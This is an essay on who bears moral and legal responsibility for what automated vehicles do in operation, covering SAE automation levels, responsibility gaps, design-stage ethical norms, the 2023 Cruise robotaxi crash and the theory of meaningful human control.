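# Responsibility During the Operation of Automated Driving Systems: Whether a New Theoretical Framework Is Needed

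## Who takes part in the operation of an automated vehicle, and what responsibility means

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for a sustained period without anyone steering, braking or watching the road. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. By August 2026, Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, had cars on the streets of 15 US cities. The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

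When an automated vehicle crashes, there may be no driver to question, but other people will have been involved, such as those who dispatched it, answered its request for help, or wrote its software. Operational responsibility is responsibility for what a vehicle does while it is in service, and it belongs to the people and companies that run, supervise or assist the vehicle. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of them bear it, for what, and under what conditions.

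### The driving task and the levels of automation

Most of the vocabulary comes from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industries. The definitions start from the driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, looking out for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination or deciding whether to set out, choices that a company often makes in a driverless fleet.

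Nearly every system works only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its engineers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather, and hours of the day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The manufacturer sets the ODD and may do so for commercial as well as technical reasons. When something breaks or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, a person or the ADS must perform the fallback, which means taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. The level of automation depends on who does which part of the driving task and who handles the fallback.

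| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Who has a role while the vehicle is in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Driver; developer |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver; developer |
| 3 | ADS | ADS | Standby user | Standby user, in the car or at a distance; developer; safety driver during tests |
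| 4 | ADS | ADS | ADS | Operating company or private owner; dispatcher; remote assistant; sometimes a remote driver; developer; safety driver during tests |
| 5 | ADS | ADS | ADS | As at Level 4, but with no ODD limits |

Levels 1 and 2 are commonly called driver assistance, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so a car's level and the role of the person in the driver's seat can change several times in a trip. Roles also depend on the system's design, not on what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

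SAE International's levels of driving automation do not settle who is responsible for a crash. SAE calls the levels technical rather than legal and leaves the word "operator" undefined. It also strongly discourages using the word "control" loosely, because it means different things to engineers, lawyers and the public. This is awkward because most of the philosophical argument about responsibility depends on control.

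### The people and companies involved

The driver of a Level 2 car must supervise the system constantly and step in as soon as it errs. At Level 3 the duty is narrower. The standby user (SAE's "fallback-ready user") may stop watching the road but must respond when the ADS issues a request to intervene. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE compares the user's readiness to being able to notice a telephone ring without watching the telephone. The standby user must also respond to obvious mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

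At Level 4, the people in the car are normally passengers. During tests, however, a safety driver, usually an employee, sits at the wheel, watches the ADS and takes over if it goes wrong. In regular service, people help remotely. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. For example, if the car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle.

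Remote assistance and remote driving can look the same from the outside. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the remote person's input enters the vehicle's software, which works in three stages of sensing, planning and acting. If the software uses the input only for sensing or planning, the person is assisting. If the input goes directly to the controllers and actuators that move the car, the person is driving. A remote assistant could sit at a steering wheel and pedals, with the software treating a turn of the wheel as a hint about whether an object ahead is solid. Remote staff therefore cannot always tell from their equipment which job they are doing, and they need to be told.

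Besides the remote staff, an operating company takes part in running the vehicle. According to SAE International, its work includes checking that vehicles are fit for the road, dispatching them, arranging remote assistance, repairing them, and acting as "the responsible agent" towards police and emergency services. The developer, which may be the same firm, builds the ADS and later sends updates that can change how a vehicle behaves after the operating company has checked it. SAE's categories of human user are driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant; they don't name the safety driver or the developer.

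### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for automated vehicles often use the word in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in 1968, and later writers have reworked his list. Five senses are useful here. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about an outcome. Active responsibility is a duty, held in advance, to achieve or prevent something. Accountability means owing others an explanation. Culpability means deserving blame, and liability means having to pay or be punished under the law.

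Suppose a driverless taxi stops at night before a man kneeling in its lane to gather spilled shopping, and sends a request for help. The remote assistant's video froze several seconds earlier and still shows an empty road, so the assistant clears the car to go on. The car hits the man and breaks his leg. Its sensors had detected him, but since an update the week before, the software has given an assistant's answer more weight than its own detections. (Shi and colleagues warn that a remote assistant's input can lead a system to disregard an object it has already detected.) The shift manager had heard twice that evening that the video was freezing, but kept the cars in service. The taxi company rents its cars from a leasing firm, in a country where a vehicle's owner pays for injuries regardless of fault.

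The remote assistant is most directly responsible in the causal sense, because the assistant's click set the car moving. The taxi company had active responsibility, since it was supposed to ensure that its assistants could trust what they saw. The developer must explain what happened, because only its engineers can tell the injured man why the software overrode its own sensors. The shift manager deserves the blame for knowing of the danger and failing to end it when that was possible. The leasing firm has to pay for the harm even though it did nothing wrong.

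In real crashes, one party usually bears several of these responsibilities at once. Even so, a rule that determines who pays does not settle the other four.

When a machine performs much of a task, a person can easily have a duty but little causal influence over the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give several reasons. The person may lack the authority to carry out their task, or the system may be too opaque for them to use the authority they have. Chance may also play so large a part that even a free and well-informed intervention barely changes the odds. The law may still hold that person fully responsible.

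### Control, knowledge and Matthias's gap

Blame has stricter conditions than causation or liability. On the classical view, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could freely decide what to do and had a suitable alternative (the control condition), and knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition). Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless the failure was their own fault. The remote assistant in the example did not know that the picture had frozen, whereas the shift manager met both conditions.

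In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias asked what happens to these conditions when machines learn. He argued that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Because the manual describes what the machine will do, the operator can predict its behavior and takes on responsibility by switching it on. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a NASA technician is steering a Mars rover by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blows up, and the rover falls into a hole. Society then blames no one and absorbs the loss.

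Matthias then changed the example so that the rover drives itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and chooses its path by comparing the ground ahead with those records. The rover falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the choice of path depended on data the rover gathered on Mars.

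Matthias drew a general argument from cases like this. Machines that learn by trial and error while in use must sometimes make mistakes, because that is how they improve. Human supervision in real time is often impossible, or so expensive that it defeats the purpose of the machine. Society will not give up such machines. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, because nobody has enough control over them. Matthias called this the responsibility gap and held that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge it.

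Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that changes its own behaviour while operating. If the software in a fleet of cars changes only when the developer sends an update, someone chose to release each version, and one can ask what they knew about it. The argument also sets a high standard for what counts as knowledge. Matthias dismissed statistical prediction because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not tell anyone what a particular lift will do today. Similarly, an operating company may know its fleet's crash rate but be unable to foresee the next crash. If knowing the crash rate is enough for blame, Matthias's responsibility gap is much smaller.

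### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that learning machines are only one of the causes.

A culpability gap arises when harm follows from wrong conduct but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. One example is a car with one driver, an ADS from a carmaker, digital systems from a second company, machine learning from a third, and data from many other drivers. Agencies also set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. If the car crashes, it may be that none of these parties could have foreseen or avoided it. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such cases long before AI, and political theorists call this "the problem of many hands". AI makes it worse by adding software whose workings even its designers may not understand.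 As a result, people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may blame a scapegoat.

A moral accountability gap arises when one person cannot explain an outcome to another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program cannot tell a patient why it reached its diagnosis, and a remote assistant may likewise be unable to explain why a car stopped. The causes include technical opacity, long chains of decisions in which people lose sight of their own part, and trade secrecy, which can hide how software works even when its makers understand it.

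Public bodies, too, must explain their decisions to courts, parliaments and citizens. A public accountability gap arises when discretion passes from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms that voters cannot question. A transport authority running driverless buses on a contractor's software would face this problem.

The active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong. Some people who design, run or use a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that side effects are someone else's concern. Others may know their duty but lack the training, ability or motivation to fulfil it, like soldiers who misuse a new weapon because they are badly prepared and under pressure from superiors.

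Liability is not a separate item on this list. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explains that culpability, public accountability and active responsibility each have a moral and a legal side, which often overlap but never fully coincide. It defines a responsibility gap for automated driving broadly, as a case where it is unclear who was supposed to prevent a bad outcome and who is morally and legally responsible for it. This definition covers both the injured man's complaint and the taxi company's failure to decide, before the evening shift, whose job it was to pull the cars off the road.

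### The question and three possible answers

Designers build norms into an automated vehicle before its release, and philosophers and lawyers already have theories of responsibility. Are those norms and theories together enough to determine who is responsible for what the vehicle does once it is in use, or is a new theoretical framework needed?

Any adequate framework must identify who is responsible and in what sense. It must also set the conditions each party has to meet, such as what a remote assistant must be able to see, or what a company must know about an update before it sends its cars out. Finally, it must specify when responsibility passes from one party to another, whether that is when a request to intervene sounds, when the standby user takes hold of the wheel, or at some point in between.

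One possible answer is that design ethics is enough. On this view, no moral work remains once designers have built the right norms into the vehicle. The vehicle only applies those norms during operation, and whoever chose the norms is responsible for the results.

Another view is that existing theory can be extended. The main candidate is meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues have developed for automated driving. It requires an automated system to stay answerable to human reasons and to identifiable humans even when no one is steering. Some philosophers go further and deny that there is a troubling responsibility gap, in which case existing theories would need little or no extension.

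The remaining answer is that operation needs a new theory of responsibility. The strongest premise for this answer comes from Matthias, who argues that the traditional concepts of responsibility fail for machines nobody can sufficiently predict or control. He ends his paper with a call to address the gap "in moral practice and legislation", but he does not propose a theory or specify what that practice or legislation would have to contain.

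## What norms built into the vehicle settle, and what they leave open

People who think design ethics is enough rely on design-stage norms, which are the ethical, legal and social rules that engineers build into a vehicle's behaviour before its release. Somebody chooses the values, engineers turn them into rules or numbers, and testers check the result.

### From values to numbers

Value-sensitive design is a general method for choosing which values to build into a technology. Designers list everyone the technology will affect, including people who never use it, such as cyclists and residents in the case of a car. They ask what each group cares about, adjust the technical design where those values conflict, and repeat the process as the design develops.

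Public bodies have also proposed starting values. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. It put human life above animals and property, and it forbade software to choose between possible victims by age, sex or physical condition. It also held that engineers cannot standardise in advance how to resolve genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. In 2020 a European Commission expert group made recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) object that the European advice on crash dilemmas assumes the crash is unavoidable and gives little help with everyday driving conflicts.

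None of these documents specifies how much room a vehicle should leave beside a bicycle. Someone has to translate the value into software, usually in one of two ways. A hard constraint makes the vehicle discard every path that breaks a rule. A penalty counts against such a path, but the vehicle may still take it if the alternatives are worse. For example, the planner in Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, adds up weighted penalties for a path's length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and violations of traffic rules, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Normally the weight on forbidden areas is so large that the planner treats them much like obstacles. If an engineer lowers that weight, the car will cross a solid line to get past something slow.

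Some software contains no such rule. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to drive by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most of these systems are trained to succeed at the task but have no explicit layer that checks traffic rules, so nobody can be sure that their manoeuvres are legal.

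United Nations guidelines test an automated vehicle by comparing it with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver, for instance when another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes. As Suryana and colleagues point out, these tests are ethically easy, because everyone benefits when the vehicle avoids a collision. They give no guidance for cases where one road user gains at another's expense.

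### Three ways past a cyclist

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a way to quantify such conflicts by measuring how well a system meets the tracking requirement, which is that its behaviour respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In their simulation, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane rural road. The speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic, but overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants plenty of room and no car lingering behind.

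The method gives each path a score between 0 and 1 for each person at every moment, then averages the scores over the whole path. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side. It drops to 0.82 when the car is one metre over the line and to 0.55 at three metres. The driver's score starts to fall once the car has followed the cyclist for longer than the driver will tolerate, and each further second takes off about 18%. The cyclist's score falls when the car is too near, and falls further if it stays near for too long. The total for a path is:

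S = B × (w₁ × policymaker's score + w₂ × driver's score + w₃ × cyclist's score)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are how much each person counts, and they add up to 1. B is a penalty for unequal weights. It equals 1 when everyone counts equally and 0 when someone does not count at all.

The scores in this table are illustrative, but the choices follow the pattern Suryana and colleagues found. The totals leave out B because it would multiply them all by the same number and so would not affect which path is chosen.

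| | Close overtake | Wide overtake | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker's score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Driver's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Cyclist's score | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total with equal weights | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Total with cyclist 0.6, others 0.2 each | 0.73 | **0.80** | 0.58 |
| Total with policymaker 0.8, others 0.1 each | 0.88 | 0.73 | **0.89** |

With equal weights, the close overtake narrowly scores highest, at (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.60) ÷ 3, or 0.82. Giving the cyclist more weight makes the car swing out wide, and giving the policymaker most of the weight makes it stay behind. A small change in weight can change what the car does. If the driver and cyclist share the remaining weight equally, the car breaks the law when the policymaker's weight is 0.75 and obeys it at 0.78.

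Whoever sets the weights therefore decides when every car in a fleet will break traffic law. Suryana and colleagues do not say what the weights should be. Equal weights are not necessarily neutral, since in their simulation they favoured the path that left the cyclist the least room. A police officer might also reject the policymaker's sliding scale and consider only whether the car crossed the line.

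The method makes the designers' choice visible. An inspector who knows the weights can ask why the cyclist got a third, and one who knows only the car's path can work out which weights would have produced it. This helps with accountability for the design if someone keeps a record of the weights and has to explain them.

### What experts would have the car do

Suryana and colleagues asked experts on automated vehicles which reasons a car should take into account when it plans a manoeuvre. They approached 35 experts and interviewed 18: 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The interviewees' fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law. The interviews began with open questions on this topic.

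The researchers drew 13 categories of reasons from the answers. Some concern society at large: obeying the law, behaving in ways other people see as legitimate, fairness, the environment, and adapting to local customs. Others concern the trip and the people nearby, such as safety, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance, and clear communication with other road users. The last three concern keeping the vehicle under control: monitoring the road continuously, warning drivers in good time before they must take over, and not relying on drivers to stay alert.

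The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist who was travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line made overtaking illegal, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting. Several experts thought the car should overtake anyway, arguing that staying behind could hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and put the cyclist under stress. Only the one specialist in law said the car should stay behind. Across the interviews, the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and the law as a default that could be overridden.

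This is weaker evidence than a vote would be. The researchers asked what the road users would do next and why, so the views on what the car *should* do came only from experts who volunteered them. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, while another cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic. The law also varied. A British expert noted that UK drivers may overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph.

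If safety is non-negotiable, a plain weighted sum is unsuitable, because enough saved time can always justify a slightly closer pass. Engineers could instead make a minimum clearance a hard constraint and weigh only the remaining reasons. That would be a better design, and the interviews support it.

Several experts, though, expected an impatient human driver to solve the problem by taking the wheel and overtaking. The carmaker could then say that its product obeys the law, while the driver commits the offence that the design made tempting. In a driverless taxi nobody can take the wheel, so the company has to solve the problem in software or hand it to remote staff.

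### The Cruise crash

A 2023 crash involving a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), shows that a sensible norm can lead to a bad outcome in the wrong situation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

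On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for 100 feet, but its software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car.

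The pull-over followed a norm set at the design stage. Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to seek a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Moving out of traffic makes sense after a light bump, and the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. It also conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

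The Cruise car had already failed to follow another norm before the collision. California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The car instead sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but the car was going faster as a result when the Nissan threw her back.

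### What the design left to others

Cruise staff defended the car by saying that nobody could have foreseen the chain of events, and some called the idea of tracking the woman through it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that designers didn't need to predict the exact sequence, because they could have required the car to locate every pedestrian nearby, including anyone underneath it, before moving again. This fair criticism of the design weakens the excuse that the case was unforeseeable. A cautious general rule can cover many situations that nobody has imagined, but a designer who writes one admits that someone else may have to judge the particular case.

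At Cruise, that would have been the remote assistants, contractors in Arizona. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled, "You could see and hear the bumps". By then the car was already pulling over. Its designers had not given the assistants time to help. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for them, and suspects earlier complaints about Cruise cars blocking the streets had made the designers eager to clear the lane.

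People at Cruise made other decisions that were never part of the software. Cruise had chosen to run the car without a safety driver. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. The company had a written plan for responding to serious crashes, but staff abandoned it that night as "too manually intensive". A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, and its chief executive then kept the fleet running on the grounds that the event was extremely rare.

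Software also changes after release. In early November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. For automated cars, a recall often means new software, and so new norms. The cars had stayed on Californian roads for three weeks after the crash, until the state suspended the company's permits. During those weeks, someone at Cruise had to decide whether the old behaviour was still acceptable, because the original design did not settle that question.

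A rule for correct behaviour also does not identify who must answer when it fails. "Pull over after a minor collision" is an instruction to a car. When that manoeuvre injured a woman, those who might have had to answer for it included the engineers who wrote it, the managers who removed the safety driver, the contractors who watched, and the executives who kept the fleet in service. Even a perfect rule would have left open which of these people owed her an explanation.

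Cruise explained the dragging poorly to officials. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator that licenses its taxi service. In those briefings, Cruise staff played a video and waited for questions without mentioning the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

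However, Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, so GM's role as majority owner remains unclear. The US Justice Department had opened its own inquiry by January 2024 (Liedtke, 2024).

### Enforcing norms while the vehicle drives

Design can continue after a vehicle is released. If software can check the vehicle's conduct against its norms during every trip, and engineers can correct those norms when they fail, defenders of design ethics can answer much of this criticism.

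In one attempt, Suryana and colleagues built a supervision system that calculates scores for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist throughout the trip and makes the planner look for a new path whenever one falls below 0.7. In a simulation without the system, the car trailed the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the system, the driver's score fell below the threshold after about 11.5 seconds, the planner found a path through the opposite lane, and the car arrived in 18 seconds.

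Suryana and colleagues say that the supervisor detects conflicts but does not resolve them. In their simulation, the driver's impatience set off an illegal manoeuvre, and nothing in the system determined whether impatience justified it. Somebody had chosen 10 seconds as the limit of the driver's patience and 0.7 as the score that triggers a new plan. The team has tested the system only in a simple simulation with one cyclist.

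*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, using SLEEC rules to express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each rule pairs a condition with an action and may have exceptions, which can have their own exceptions. One rule is for a robot that helps patients exercise. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, or asks what the patient wants if it has already offered encouragement. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

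A separate program monitors the robot's situation, determines which rule applies and overrides the robot's plans when necessary. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the program selected the right action every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average. A car travels about 65 centimetres in that time at 19 mph, the Cruise car's top speed before the crash, so the delay would often be tolerable on the road. The delay grows with the number of rules and exceptions, but for a set about as large as a published collection of 39 rules, the part that evaluates the rules took only about 15 milliseconds.

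These results show that a machine can reliably follow ethical rules once it has them, but not that the rules are right or complete. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that an incomplete set can let a system behave unacceptably. The tests also fed the program simulated conditions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when sensors get the situation wrong. In the Cruise case, a rule against moving with a person trapped underneath would not have helped, because the car's software never recognised that anyone was there.

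Engineers can upload new SLEEC rules while a system is running, without rewriting the rest of its software. This is an advantage over norms fixed at release, and it gives designers a practical way to meet their continuing duties. But someone has to notice that a rule is failing, write a better one, approve it and decide whether the fleet may keep driving in the meantime. De Sanctis and colleagues' architecture includes experts who revise the rules and an administrator who configures the system and inspects its logs. These are operational jobs, and the people who do them need not be the original designers. The German ethics commission had already expected accountability to move from drivers to the manufacturers and operators of automated systems.

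Run-time enforcement therefore removes a good part of the problem. It can catch departures from known norms, correct bad norms sooner, and record which rule the vehicle applied. It helps much less with questions of staffing, when and where to run the fleet, and who must answer for a failure.

If the car in the Cruise crash had followed a rule to stay put after any collision, and to pull over only once a remote assistant confirmed that nobody was near or under it, it very probably would not have dragged the woman. The rule would have applied because the car had detected a collision, even though it misjudged the kind. But the decision to move would have been left to an assistant hundreds of miles away. How Cruise ran its service would have determined whether that assistant could see under the car, had time to look, and felt free to leave it blocking the street.

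## Meaningful human control and its two conditions

Many people influence a driverless vehicle without steering it, such as a remote assistant who decides whether a stopped car may move. Meaningful human control (MHC) is a theory of when such people are in control of the vehicle. Its two conditions are tracking, which concerns how the system responds to people's reasons, and tracing, which concerns what the people involved understand.

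### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the British campaign group Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of that debate. According to an analysis on Just Security, a website about law and national security, advocates of the idea worried that nobody might be accountable for what the weapons did, that people might shift the moral burden of killing onto machines, and that the weapons might get out of control on the battlefield.

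The principle won wide support, but neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argued that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but may have too little information and too few options to influence what happens. Even someone with a large causal influence may lack control, because they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or because they misjudge what the machine can do.

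Some scholars held that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when they plan an operation and choose the weapons. Driverless fleets raise a similar question about whether somebody must approve each risky manoeuvre or whether it is enough to choose the streets and hours carefully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that a controller can be far from the attack in space and time. But they denied that current targeting procedures guarantee control, because a commander can follow them all and still not understand the weapon.

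### Reasons and ownership

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them. For compatibilists, handing a decision to a machine does not automatically remove human responsibility. Responsibility depends on the process, or "mechanism", that leads to the action.

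Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires the mechanism to respond to reasons. Across a wide enough range of circumstances, it must recognise a strong reason to act, or not to act, and produce the right behaviour. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he should go out, yet his phobia keeps him indoors. He recognises the reason, but his behaviour does not respond to it. The requirement concerns what the mechanism would do if the reasons were different, and the person need not have been able to bring those other circumstances about. This makes it more lenient than the classical control condition, which demands a suitable alternative.

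The mechanism must also be the person's own. People take ownership of it by seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them as a result. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew they were relying on chance. A victim of brainwashing does not own the mechanism behind their behaviour, even if it responds to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

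Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extended the mechanism beyond a single mind. Some philosophers argue that tools can be part of how a person thinks and decides. If so, an automated vehicle can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and one can ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software, roads and rules responds to reasons, and who owns it. This is a large extension of Fischer and Ravizza's account, which was mainly concerned with one person's mind. Many people shape what a driverless taxi does, and most of them never meet.

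### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however much software and hardware lies between the people and the result.

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A belief tracks the truth when the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

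MHC requires a system to track both the facts and people's reasons. For a driverless taxi that has just hit something, this means roughly that:

- if someone were under the car, the system would register it;
- if nobody were there, it would not;
- if the relevant people had different moral reasons, the car would behave differently.

The Cruise car in San Francisco failed on the facts, because it pulled over just as it would have if nobody had been underneath.

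Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems, and say that somebody must set a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose. Changing the surroundings can also improve tracking. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under MHC if it runs in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. An operating company can therefore improve tracking by choosing its routes carefully, without changing the software.

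A system can meet the condition and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that the weapon is under MHC, because it follows the commander's reasons even though they are wrong, and that the commander is clearly culpable.

### Tracing

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. The driver could not control the car properly at the time, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

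Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to cases with several people and a machine. Before a flight, an airline pilot should check whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to do their duty, for instance by letting them override automatic collision avoidance. But the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has failed, responsibility may lie with that person instead. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check needlessly difficult.

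A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of its effects and their role.

This person might be a driver or a designer. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) also mentions employees of a back-up control centre.

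The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this creates a responsibility gap, because no individual understands both. The same gap can arise when a carmaker knows the weaknesses of its driver assistance but leaves the responsibility to a driver who does not know them.

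Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more than the weak phrase "in a position to understand" requires, which a company might claim to satisfy by giving each new remote assistant a thick manual. They argue that a commander's official duty to assess a weapon does not show that the commander can assess it. For cars, they call for research into what drivers can actually do, and for new training and licensing where drivers fall short. In a later version of the theory, Santoni de Sio and colleagues require practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge, and treat both as matters of degree.

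### The proximity scale

Many reasons can influence a vehicle's behaviour at once. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio devised a proximity scale that orders these reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Their main example is the dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or the software can drive.

When such a car steers right, the reason may be that the driver intends to leave the motorway, or wants to go home, get to bed early, or do well at work the next day. The intention to steer right is the most proximal, or nearest, reason. Plans such as getting home are more distal, or distant. They are usually further from the action in time and more complex, since one plan involves many turns and changes of speed. Society's values and laws are the most distal. Drivers typically supply the immediate intentions and plans, while governments express more distal reasons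 through traffic law.

The scale helps explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla with its driver assistance switched on mistook a large white lorry for part of the sky. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked in time, so it tracked his immediate intentions about as well as an ordinary car does. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car tracked that plan badly. It failed to detect the lorry. It also failed to detect that he was unready to step in, and might have slowed down and stopped if it had. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control, provided it makes the car respond better to the relevant human reasons.

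### A driver in a hurry

For example, a driver who is late for a flight might press the accelerator of a dual-mode car to reach 70 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. The driver's intention to speed up is at the near end of the scale, the plan to catch the flight is further away, and the speed limit is further still. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as a sample rule for such conflicts, that the car should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. Under this rule, the car would stay at 50.

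The car tracks the lawmakers' reason over the driver's conflicting one. According to the theory, it can still be under meaningful human control even though the driver has lost control of its speed.

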